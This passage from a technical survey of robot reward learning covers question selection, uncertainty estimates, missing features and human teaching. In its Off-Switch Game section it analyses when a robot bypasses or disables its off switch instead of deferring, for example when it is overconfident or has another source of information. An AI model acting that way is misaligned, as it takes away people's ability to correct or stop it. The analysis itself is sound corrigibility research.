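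People also have to wait while the robot chooses. In an earlier study with volume removal, users complained that each question took about 45 seconds to generate. Bıyık and colleagues avoided this delay by generating 500,000 random questions in advance and searching only among those. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) chose several questions at a time and reported that their algorithm needs few questions and computes them quickly.

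### When to stop asking

A designer can give each question a penalty, such as one for the time it takes to answer, and have the robot choose the question with the highest score, which is its information gain minus its penalty. Bıyık and colleagues proved that the robot should stop asking when the best remaining question has a negative score. They reason that answers give overlapping information, so later questions should be worth no more on average than the best one available now.

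However, the proof compares fixed lists of questions, whereas a robot can choose each question after hearing the last answer. Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the person cares about the laptop. The trade-off question is then worth 0.06 bits. If the person surprises the robot by choosing the faster path, the robot's belief falls to 81%, and a similar question is worth 0.20 bits. If each question lowers the score by 0.09 bits, a robot following the rule stops immediately. But it would have a positive expected score, about 0.01 bits, if it asked one question and then up to two more, continuing only while the answers surprised it.

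That gain is tiny, so the rule still seems reasonable. Bıyık's 2022 thesis withdraws the 2019 paper's guarantee that looking one question ahead is nearly as good as planning the whole series, because the mathematical property behind the guarantee doesn't extend to questions that depend on earlier answers. The evidence for looking one question ahead is therefore mostly experimental.

### Uncertainty in a neural network

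Estimating information gain requires samples from the posterior. For a reward with a few feature weights, a standard algorithm, Metropolis–Hastings, can provide them. It moves at random through the possible weights, accepting or rejecting each move so that it spends most of its time where the posterior is high. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, so sampling this way takes a lot of computation.

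A Gaussian process offers more flexibility than a weighted sum without using a neural network. It is a probability distribution over functions, and it usually assumes that similar trajectories have similar rewards. Its reward estimates are therefore fairly certain near trajectories the person has compared and uncertain elsewhere. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, used a Gaussian process to choose which comparisons to ask the person to make. A Gaussian process could suit a mini-golf game with eight targets of different value, where the reward needn't rise or fall steadily with the angle of the shot. The designer still has to choose the features by hand.

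The most common approach for neural networks is to train an ensemble of several networks, often five, from different random starting points and treat each one as a sample from the posterior. The robot is uncertain where their predictions differ. Dropout takes less computation because it uses one network and switches off random parts of it for each prediction, but researchers disagree about how well this represents uncertainty.

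Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, treat the problem as one of filtering. Engineers use a Kalman filter to track something they can't observe directly, such as an aircraft's position, from a series of noisy measurements. The filter keeps a best estimate and a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain each part of the estimate is and how the errors are related. In their method, PreferenceEKF, the network's weights take the place of the aircraft's position and the person's answers take the place of the measurements. After each answer,

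new estimate = old estimate + K × (answer − predicted probability)

The answer is 1 if the person chose the first clip and 0 if they chose the second. The Kalman gain K is larger for weights that are uncertain and that affect the prediction, so a surprising answer changes those weights the most. A basic Kalman filter requires a linear model, but the Boltzmann model isn't linear, so the method uses an extended Kalman filter, which replaces the curve with a straight line near the current estimate.

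The covariance matrix would be far too large for the full network. With 5,000 weights, it would have 25 million entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore let the weights θ vary in only 200 directions:

θ = A z + θ*

θ* is a starting point that comes from ordinary training on a small initial set of answers. The columns of A are the main directions in which the weights moved during that training, and z holds the 200 numbers that the filter tracks. Its covariance matrix has 40,000 entries. To choose a question, the robot samples values of z, converts each into a full network and calculates the information gain as before. Random directions also work if there are enough of them, and then the method doesn't need the initial answers.

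Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated tasks, including walking, navigating mazes and twirling a pen with a robot hand. They limited each method to 60 questions about short clips, which a computer answered using the Boltzmann model and the task's true reward. Averaged over the tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted new answers at least as well as four other methods, including ensembles and dropout. It trained about five times as fast as an ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as the slowest method, mainly because the others retrained on all the earlier answers after each new one.

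The way the robot chose questions also mattered. Information gain was the only scoring rule tested with which all five methods did at least as well as they did with random questions, so a robot that uses a poor rule can evidently learn more slowly than one that asks at random.

The researchers then trained agents on the learned rewards. Agents performed similarly whichever method was used, and as well as or slightly worse than agents trained on the true reward. PreferenceEKF's advantages are therefore its speed and its ability to predict preferences, but the experiments don't show that it produces better behaviour.

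### Can the robot trust these estimates?

A model is well calibrated if the answers it predicts with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Zhou and Biyik measured calibration with expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. They also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened. Of the five methods, PreferenceEKF had the lowest calibration error and the second-best Brier score, behind an ensemble that chose its own questions.

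This is weak evidence that a household robot's confidence would be justified. The test covered one walking task with three random seeds. The simulated answers in the main experiments came from the same Boltzmann model that the methods assumed, so these results don't show whether the methods are calibrated when that model is wrong. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowd workers instead, none of the methods predicted them well. The researchers attribute this to disagreement between the workers, which a filter with a single best estimate can't represent. It's also unclear whether 200 directions would be enough for much larger networks, such as the reward models used for text.

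Being calibrated about a person's answers is also different from being calibrated about the reward. A robot that only asks about paths equally far from the laptop can be perfectly calibrated by giving each answer a 50% chance, and still not know whether the person cares about the laptop.

### When information is worth having

Information gain gives equal weight to every bit about the reward, whether or not it affects what the robot does. Suppose the detour around the laptop reduces the reward by 0.62 on the next trip. At even odds, the robot would go past the laptop, because keeping away is worth only 0.50 on average. If the person answers the trade-off question in favour of keeping away, the robot's belief rises to 0.82 and it takes the detour. There is a 50% chance of that answer, and the detour is then better by about 0.20, so asking the question adds 0.10 to the expected reward. If the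 detour reduces the reward by 0.9, the robot goes past the laptop whatever the answer, so the question adds no reward on this trip even though it still yields 0.31 bits.

This second way of valuing information also applies when the robot is about to act and has to decide whether to let somebody stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed this decision. The robot has a possible action in mind, which is worth U to the person, but it doesn't know U. It has three choices:

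- It can act immediately and bypass the off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can defer, by announcing the action and waiting. The person then either allows it, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

The robot is designed to maximise the person's reward and gets no separate reward for staying switched on. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the person knows which case is true and never errs, they allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so deferring to them yields 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

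Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the other choices, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad, because the person's decision gives the robot information about U. If the robot believed instead that the off switch was triggered at random, as if by a power cut, it would have no reason to prefer waiting.

### When the person can err

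Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. Deferring yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

This is better than acting immediately as long as e is below 40%. The threshold is 40% because that is the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. More generally, if the action is worth +10 with probability p, and p is at least one half, the robot should defer when

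e < 1 − p

When the stakes are equal, the robot should let the person decide if the person is less likely to be wrong. A robot that is certain of U should never defer to someone who might err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right result. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the child an off switch.

A fixed error rate is a harsh assumption, because people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under Boltzmann rationality, the chance that the person allows the action is 1 / (1 + exp(−βU)). With U at +10 or −10, the error rate reaches 40% only if β is as low as 0.04. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined this model with a bell-shaped belief about U, with mean μ and variance σ², and derived the advantage of deferring over the better of the other two choices:

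Δ = σ² × average slope − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is how quickly the person's chance of allowing the action rises with U, so it measures how well their decision reflects what they want. P(correction) is the chance that they overrule the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if those corrections were random. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain enough and the person responsive enough for the first term to exceed the second.

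### Wrong models and misplaced confidence

The robot has to estimate e with a human model. Suppose the person in the example errs 10% of the time, but the robot mistakes their haste or forgetfulness for incompetence and assumes an error rate of 50%. It then acts immediately and gets 2 on average, when deferring would have yielded 5. The opposite mistake loses less here. If the robot trusts and defers to somebody who decides by tossing a coin, it gets 1 on average instead of the 2 it would get by acting.

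An overconfident posterior has a similar effect. Suppose the true chance that the action is good is 0.6, but the robot puts it at 0.95. If the person errs 10% of the time, the robot expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from deferring, so it acts. In fact, acting yields 2 on average and deferring yields 5, so the robot does worse by bypassing the person, even though it is trying to do what they want.

Misspecification can produce this kind of confidence. The robot that watched an impatient person choose a nearby reward three times became more than 99.9% sure of its conclusion, although the choices gave it almost no information. Such a robot would also expect to learn little from asking, because it calculates information gain from the same posterior. Asking and deferring can therefore both fail as safeguards at the same time.

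Higher stakes give the robot somewhat more reason to defer. If the bad outcome were worth −100 instead of −10, a robot that was 95% sure of a good outcome should still defer unless the person erred more than about 34% of the time. But the robot has to account for the possibility of such a bad outcome, and it may not if its features leave out whatever makes the outcome bad.

Too much uncertainty can make a robot less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that received a noisy estimate of U and had varying confidence in it. The robots produced the most value for people when their uncertainty matched what Bayes' rule justified. Extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to defer, but it also left the robot unsure which action to propose, especially when it had many to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between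 the robot's uncertainty and the person's irrationality.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that estimates the person's rewards from preferences they communicate. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off switch. Otherwise, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to leave the switch alone but not sufficient, as the 40% threshold shows. The paper's worked example assumes that the person and the robot both know the prior, which is unlikely in practice, according to the paper's conclusion.

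In the original game, the person's decision is also the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with another source might disable the switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself whether to act.

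## What if the person overlooks something, or the robot cannot represent it?

Most of the methods so far assume that the robot's candidate reward functions include the one the person has in mind. This assumption fails if the person wants hot coffee kept away from their body and the robot has no feature for distance to people. No setting of its weights then describes what the person wants, so the robot needs a new feature. A different problem arises if the robot has the feature but the person paid no attention to it while teaching because they were busy keeping the cup level. In that case, the robot needs better evidence about the feature.

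### Pushes the robot cannot explain

Bayes' rule doesn't reveal a missing feature by itself. The probabilities must add up to one, so if every candidate explains the behaviour badly, the least bad one gains probability. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm away from their body. The robot's only feature is distance to the table. The push happens to bring the arm slightly closer to the table, so a robot using the earlier rule for learning from pushes concludes that the person wants the arm to stay low.

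Their remedy looks at how much effort the person spent. Somebody who wanted the arm closer to the table would have pushed straight down. The robot therefore works out the smallest push, u*, that would have had the same effect on its known features as the actual push, u. It then estimates the rationality parameter from the difference:

β̂ = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push. In a simplified two-dimensional case, suppose the person pushes the arm 1 unit down and 3 units sideways, and the robot's only feature is height. The push has a squared size of 10, while a push straight down with the same effect on height has a squared size of 1. This gives β̂ = 2 / (2 × 9), or 0.11. If the person had pushed only 0.3 units sideways, β̂ would be 11. A low β̂ suggests that the person was trying to correct something other than height.

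The robot then learns less from pushes that it can't explain:

θ_new = θ_old + α × q × [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The new term, q, is the probability that the push concerned a feature the robot can represent. It depends on β̂ and on how much the push changed the known features. When q = 1, the rule is the same as the earlier one, and when q = 0, the robot ignores the push.

To find out which values of β̂ to expect, the researchers asked 12 people to push a seven-jointed arm once each time it carried a cup, to change its distance from the table, its distance from them, or the angle of the cup. They then recalculated β̂ as if the robot had different sets of features. It was significantly higher when the robot had the feature that the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). When the robot lacked that feature, β̂ was close to zero, but the push still changed the known features enough to mislead a robot that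 learned from every push.

In a second study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its path was closer to the ideal one with the new rule than with the old rule (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two rules did not differ significantly. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new rule, but they didn't rate the robot as any better at understanding or completing the task. That makes sense, because a robot that ignores a push its features can't explain avoids learning something false but still doesn't do what the person wanted.

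### Demonstrations the robot cannot explain

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to whole demonstrations. The robot keeps a joint posterior over the reward weights and β. Choices depend only on the product of the two, so the researchers fix the length of the weight vector at 1. That leaves β alone to measure how well a set of weights explains the behaviour.

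Suppose a person can carry the cup far from the laptop, low over the table, or away from their own body. The robot considers only two possibilities, that the person cares about the laptop or about the table, and gives each a probability of one half. Someone who cares about the laptop gets a reward of 1 from the first path and 0.3 from the third, which passes the laptop at a moderate distance. Someone who cares about the table gets a reward of 1 from the second path. All other rewards are zero.

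The person takes the third path three times to protect their clothes. If the robot fixes β at 3, its belief that the person cares about the laptop rises to 0.70 after the first demonstration and 0.92 after the third. If the robot starts with even odds that β is 0 or 3, that belief is 0.54 after the first demonstration and 0.51 after the third, while the probability that β is 0 rises to 0.98. The robot can then stop and ask what the person meant, or continue with its original plan.

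Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. When the researchers asked people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the right weights with a high β. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, β was low for every set of weights.

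The method had trouble in two other cases. In the first, which used a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently attributed them to the laptop. In the second, people had to keep the cup close to the table. Under the robot's formula, the best path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. The robot needed all 12 demonstrations to identify the weights clearly.

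A low β can mean that a feature is missing, that the person is clumsy, or that the robot's model of a good demonstration is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues treated β as a measure of the person's reliability. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a faulty human model. This may not matter much when the robot decides how much to learn, since caution is sensible in both cases, but it matters for what the robot should do next. The problem also gets harder with more flexible reward functions. A neural network can usually fit some reward to a single demonstration, so it takes many varied demonstrations to show that no reward fits them all.

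### Teaching a missing feature

Once a robot suspects a feature is missing, it can ask the person to teach it that feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced an input for this purpose called the feature trace, a path along which the missing feature steadily decreases. To teach closeness to a laptop, for example, a person puts the robot's hand near the middle of the laptop and leads it away. The robot assumes the feature is about 1 at the start and about 0 at the end. Each state on the path should also score higher than every later one, so a trace with 20 states provides 190 comparisons.

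*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extended the method and included a user study with a simulated seven-jointed arm. Learning the missing feature before the reward produced a reward that generalised better than one from a neural network trained directly on the raw state and the known features. The method also works with demonstrations instead of corrections, but the person then has to teach each feature separately before teaching the reward that combines them.

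To give a feature trace, a person must know which feature the robot is missing and be able to vary it separately from other features. It's reasonable to assume that someone who has just pushed the robot knows what is missing, since they were presumably trying to correct something. Whether they can vary it separately depends on the feature. Leading the arm away from a laptop is easy, but it's less clear what path would show a robot handling a fragile object with steadily less care. In later work, Bobu has also had people judge how similar different behaviours are, so that the robot can learn features from their answers.

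### Features that people neglect

A person who is concentrating on something else may carry a cup at varying distances from a laptop, just as they would if they didn't care about the laptop. Giving the laptop a weight of zero explains this behaviour well, so β stays high and the robot detects no problem.

Such lapses are to be expected. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, argue that demonstrating a task takes so much mental effort that people may not attend equally to everything that matters. The layout can also be at fault, for instance if an obstacle sits at the edge of the workspace where nobody needs to avoid it. They call a feature underspecified if it matters to the person but the demonstrations don't reliably convey it, and they model this by giving each feature its own β:

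P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, the demonstrations are equally likely whatever θᵢ is, so more demonstrations of the same kind won't reveal it.

To find the underspecified features, the robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. If a person is trying to stay away from the laptop, the distance from it should be similar each time. Because the amount of variation that counts as high differs between features, the researchers simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible subset of features. They recorded each feature's typical variance when the demonstrator attended to it and when they didn't. The robot compares the real demonstrations with these records and picks the most probable set of underspecified features.

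Features that don't matter also vary a lot, and the robot shouldn't waste people's time on them. The researchers therefore gave a language model, GPT-5.2, a description of the task and asked whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary. Its answers supply the common-sense part of the prior, such as the knowledge that a coffee cup may pass close to an apple.

The variance test can still miss a neglected feature if the person neglects it in the same way every time. Someone who always takes the same short cut past the laptop would pass it at nearly the same distance each time, and the robot would treat that distance as deliberate. The simulated demonstrators had no such habits, but the behavior of the Overcooked players described earlier suggests that real people repeat their mistakes.

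### Asking for better demonstrations

After the diagnosis, the robot tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle a feature, such as distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns from both sets, using different values of β, the attention given to each feature. β is low for the underspecified features and high for the rest in the original demonstrations, and the reverse in the new ones.

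The simulations used ten original demonstrations and up to five new ones. When one feature was underspecified, this method recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features, and it performed nearly as well as a version that was given the underspecified feature. Its advantage varied more when two features were underspecified.

Twelve people then taught a real robot arm to carry a mug. The robot asked for demonstrations without guidance, after showing the path it would take, or after naming the feature it was uncertain about. Normalised reward, the true reward of the robot's top-ranked paths as a share of the range among all test paths, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 when the robot showed its path.

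The difference is statistically significant but small, and it depends on how the robot weights the demonstrations. When the researchers gave every demonstration the same weights, the reward fell by 0.017 even with the explanation. When they used the special weights in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing how the robot interprets the new demonstrations, rather than from improving them. Merker and colleagues reply that the special weights are only justified if the robot has directed the person's attention, because otherwise it is unclear what the person was attending to. After the robot had only shown its path, participants often misidentified the problem.

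Naming the feature did not significantly reduce workload. Of the 12 participants, five preferred this explanation, five preferred seeing the robot's path, and two preferred no guidance. The explanation was also ambiguous. When told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a safe working distance, while others moved the arm as far away as they could.

### Asking questions instead

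*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) cites psychological research that people have limited working memory and can't focus on everything at once. A person who found a feature hard to demonstrate may find it just as hard the second time, so the researchers use the same diagnosis to choose preference queries instead of asking for another demonstration. Their method is the fullest combination so far of the parts described here, as it uses interaction data from a teacher, a psychological model of attention, and a Bayesian posterior to guide the questions.

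Usually, the robot starts from the posterior produced by the demonstrations and asks the question with the highest information gain. But that posterior can give high probability to the wrong weights for an underspecified feature, and the robot then uses its first questions to correct the error. Merker and colleagues correct the posterior before the first question. They summarise it as a bell curve over the reward weights, divide the features into three groups and edit each group separately.

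| Group of features | Centre of the prior | How tightly the prior holds the weight there |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The value learned from the demonstrations | As tightly as the demonstrations justify |
| Underspecified | Zero | Not at all, so the prior is flat |
| Irrelevant | Zero | Up to about as tightly as a typical well-taught feature |

A language model labels each feature as relevant or irrelevant ten times, and the share of "irrelevant" labels sets the strength of the last group's prior. If eight of the ten labels are "irrelevant", the prior has 80% of its full precision (the inverse of the variance). The robot can therefore still conclude that a feature matters if the person's answers suggest it does.

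The prior is flat only for the underspecified features, so most of the uncertainty is about them, and the robot's usual rule for choosing questions now favours asking about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is uncertain about and ask them to focus on it. It then assumes that β is zero for every other feature when the person answers.

Suppose the true weights are 0.8 for keeping away from the laptop and 0.6 for keeping away from the person, and the robot shows two paths, one that avoids only the laptop and one that avoids only the person. With β = 3, someone who considers both features picks the path that avoids the laptop with probability 0.65. Someone who considers only the distance to the person picks the path that avoids the person with probability 0.86. A robot that mistook this focused answer for an overall judgement would conclude that the laptop matters less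 than it does. With β set to zero for the laptop, the robot learns that distance to the person matters and learns nothing about the laptop.

### How well the questions worked

Merker and colleagues simulated a robot arm carrying a utensil near a stove and another carrying coffee near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors. Across the two scenes, they tested all 20 ways of leaving one or two relevant features underspecified. Without explanations, the edited prior recovered 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the simulated teacher neglected both the distance to the person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

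A version that only pulled the irrelevant weights towards zero beat the standard method but not the full one. Another version kept the original posterior and chose questions about the underspecified features, and it also learned more slowly than the full method. So asking about the right features isn't enough if the robot starts with misleading beliefs about them.

The user study had 12 participants and tested the edited prior and the explanation separately and together. A simulated teacher, not the participants, gave the demonstrations and neglected either the laptop or the person. Participants then answered ten questions to repair the result. The robot always had the correct diagnosis.

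| Outcome | Effect of the edited prior | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward recovered | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Ease of answering | Not significant | Easier (p = 0.002) |
| Understanding what the questions were for | Not significant | Better (p = 0.026) |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | None (p = 0.985) | Lower, about 17 instead of 25 (p = 0.002) |

Each change alone helped about the same amount, and the two together helped more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). These are strong results for 12 people, but every participant started from the same two sets of flawed demonstrations and worked towards goals the researchers had set. The study shows that people can repair these particular gaps with ten answers, once the robot has the location of each gap.

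Answering questions was much less physically demanding than giving new demonstrations had been for the people in the earlier study (3.8 versus 31.7 out of 100), as expected when pressing a button replaces moving an arm. Overall workload did not differ significantly.

### Limits of explanations and diagnoses

When only one feature was underspecified in the simulations, explanations raised the reward over the first few questions and then lowered it. This happens because the weight vector can't be longer than 1. Focused answers increase the weight of the underspecified feature but give no evidence for keeping the other weights high, so those have to shrink. If the weight for distance to the person reaches 0.9, for example, the weight for the laptop can be at most 0.44, although it should be 0.8. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot's uncertainty falls, but they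 haven't tested when or how to do this.

In the user study, explanations still helped after ten questions, even with the unedited prior. But in the simulations, explanations combined with the standard method eventually did worse than the standard method alone. One likely reason is that the simulated person could easily weigh eight features at once, so narrowing their attention only discarded information. Real people found the focused questions easier, and may not have ignored the other features as completely as the robot assumed.

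Some participants disliked judging one feature alone. One wasn't sure how much priority to give it over the others, and another preferred to balance the features themselves. This complaint resembles the fault in the simulations, because a focused question doesn't let people express how they would trade one feature against another. When participants ranked the four versions, the differences were not significant.

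The user study also avoided the problem of wrong diagnoses. In the simulations, when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for an underspecified one, it discarded what it had correctly learned from the demonstrations, so it started with a worse reward and needed several answers to recover.

Mistakes by the language model could be harder to fix. The model is prompted to judge what a typical person would consider necessary and to label doubtful features as irrelevant. If the bowl on the table is an heirloom, its owner may care about it more than the laptop, but the model has no information about this. Without an explanation, the owner's answers can gradually raise the weight on the bowl. But if an explanation directs attention elsewhere, the robot assumes that the owner is ignoring the bowl, so none of the owner's answers can change its weight. In their earlier paper, Merker and colleagues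 propose asking people whether the uncertain features matter before collecting more demonstrations. This would help the bowl's owner only if the robot asked before the language model had ruled the bowl out.

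## What changes when the person knows the robot is learning?

In Merker and colleagues' study, some people moved the robot's arm as far from the laptop as they could. They may have been exaggerating to make their preference clear to the robot. Most models of humans so far exclude this possibility, because they assume that people act as they would if nobody were learning from them.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a simple example. A robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from one demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is off limits, the person takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, somebody who only wants to reach their destination is equally likely to take either route, but somebody who wants to teach the robot will walk on the grass to show that it is allowed.

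### Showing and doing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, turned this idea into a model and tested it on people. Their teacher imagines an observer who assumes that the person is simply doing the task and who uses Bayes' rule to infer the reward. The teacher then favours paths that would lead this observer to the right answer:

P(path | reward) ∝ P_observer(reward | path)^α

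The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most informative path. In the grass example, the observer starts with even odds that the grass is fine to walk on. Seeing the person take the pavement lowers that probability to 1/3, while seeing them walk on the grass raises it to 1. So a teacher who knows that the grass is fine walks on it with probability 0.75 if α = 1 and 0.90 if α = 2, compared with 0.50 for someone who isn't teaching.

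In the first experiment, 59 online participants moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other group, the teachers, earned a bonus if a partner who would see their moves but didn't know the goal did well. Reaching the goal would reveal it whichever route they took. But for the two goals where the model predicted a difference, the teachers chose the more revealing route an average of 1.82 times out of 3, compared with 1.05 for the first group. Teachers also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

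The second experiment used tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the person two points, which makes eight possible reward functions. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe. Those who were just doing the task went straight to the goal, while those teaching the robot wandered across several safe colours and sometimes walked in loops. The teachers returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm still learned the rewards more accurately from the teachers, even though it is built on the assumption that nobody is teaching.

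People could teach in this game without losing points, because there was no penalty for crossing safe tiles, however often they did it. The teachers won as many points as the others. The experiments therefore don't show how much people would give up to teach. The participants also believed they were teaching another person, and they might treat a robot differently.

### A game with a shared reward

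A person who teaches a robot while making dinner has to balance teaching against getting dinner made. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this trade-off as a game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. Neither gets extra reward for teaching or learning. The person teaches only if a better-informed robot will increase the shared reward enough to justify the effort, and the robot learns for the same reason. The robot tries to satisfy the person's desires without adopting them as its own. For example, if it learns that somebody wants coffee in the morning, it tries to get them coffee but doesn't want any itself.

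In the paper's main example, the person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and the robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. The robot starts with no idea which is worth more and assumes that the person will make whatever is worth most.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot concludes | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
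|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | Staples are better, probably by a lot | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | Both are worth the same | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Making one paperclip and one staple is the best demonstration for the robot, although making two staples would be worth 0.02 more in itself. In return for that loss, the person gains 4.10 from the robot's better decision. With these numbers, making one of each is the best choice whenever a paperclip is worth between 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if a paperclip were worth exactly 0.50.

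The paper also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task with 500 random reward functions, in which the robot learned using the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who chose a path to suit the robot's algorithm also visited other good areas, and the robot did better afterwards. The robot learned most when it assumed the person was moderately reliable, because if it assumed perfection, the teacher could not show it the difference between reward functions with the same best path.

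The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned. The paper's method for finding the best pair of strategies makes a similar assumption, that the person and the robot can agree on their strategies in advance. People don't do this with robots, but the assumption means that the method needs only one planner for both of them, and that the robot's posterior contains everything it has to remember about the past.

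### Robots that expect a teacher

If people teach, the robot can learn more by interpreting their behaviour as teaching. But the person may anticipate this and change how they teach, and the robot may anticipate that in turn. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, looked for a point where this reasoning settles down. They kept the Boltzmann model but changed what the person cares about:

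P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q)

Q is the total reward the person and robot can expect after the action, including any benefit from what the robot learns. The robot uses this formula as its likelihood. Q depends on how the robot interprets the action, and the interpretation depends on Q, so the algorithm has to find a Q and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. Fisac and colleagues call such a robot pragmatic, after the way listeners work out what a speaker means.

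In the kitchen simulation, the person wants soup, which contains no spinach, but the robot expects salad. The person waits one turn. A robot that assumes the person acts as if the robot already knew the recipe fails to work out that they want soup. The pragmatic robot reasons that somebody who wanted salad would have added spinach, so it switches to soup.

With four recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and its simulated partner cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the robot used standard inverse reinforcement learning and the person ignored what it was learning. When the person was very unreliable (β = 1), the advantage nearly disappeared, with success rates of 29% and 24%. Fisac and colleagues calculated these figures without a user study, and their simulated people behaved exactly as the pragmatic robot expected.

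A person's actions can also have more than one stable interpretation. A person might press a red button to ask for a red object and a blue button for a blue one, but the reverse would work just as well if both the person and the robot expected it. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and a robot would need to find the same one.

### Which mistake is safer?

A designer rarely knows whether a particular person is teaching. Milli and Dragan compared a literal robot, which assumes that people simply do the task, with a pragmatic robot, which assumes that they teach. They proved that the four possible pairs always rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

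1. A teacher and a pragmatic robot
2. A teacher and a literal robot
3. A literal person and a literal robot
4. A literal person and a pragmatic robot

The proof has three steps. First, the pragmatic robot responds optimally to a teacher, so it does at least as well with a teacher as the literal robot does. Second, the teacher chose their behaviour to suit the literal robot, so the two do at least as well together as a literal person and the literal robot. Third, the literal robot responds optimally to a literal person, so it does at least as well with that person as the pragmatic robot does.

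In the grass example, suppose the short cut across the grass is worth 3 to the person if the grass is fine and −1 if it isn't, and the pavement is worth 0. After a demonstration on the pavement, the literal robot still thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the grass is fine, so it takes the short cut. The pragmatic robot is certain that a teacher would have used the grass if they could, so it stays on the pavement.

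| Average reward | Literal person | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal robot | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pragmatic robot | 0.75 | 1.50 |

The worst result comes from treating a literal person as a teacher, as the proof requires, so the literal robot is safer in the sense that its worst case is better. But in this example, the literal robot loses 0.50 by misreading a teacher, while the pragmatic robot loses 0.25 by misreading a literal person. The pragmatic robot therefore earns more on average if more than a third of people teach.

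Data from real people strengthen the case for the literal robot. Milli and Dragan gave both robots the coloured-tile demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. As the theory predicts, the pragmatic robot with literal people was significantly less accurate than the literal robot with teachers. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pragmatic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not significant.

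One reason is that people teach to different degrees. The teaching model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people trying to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in that simulation, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

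A robot that assumed a mixture of teaching and literal behaviour had a much better model of these people, but its guesses about the reward were no better. As with Ghosal and colleagues' short-sighted simulated people, predicting behaviour well was not enough to infer the reward well.

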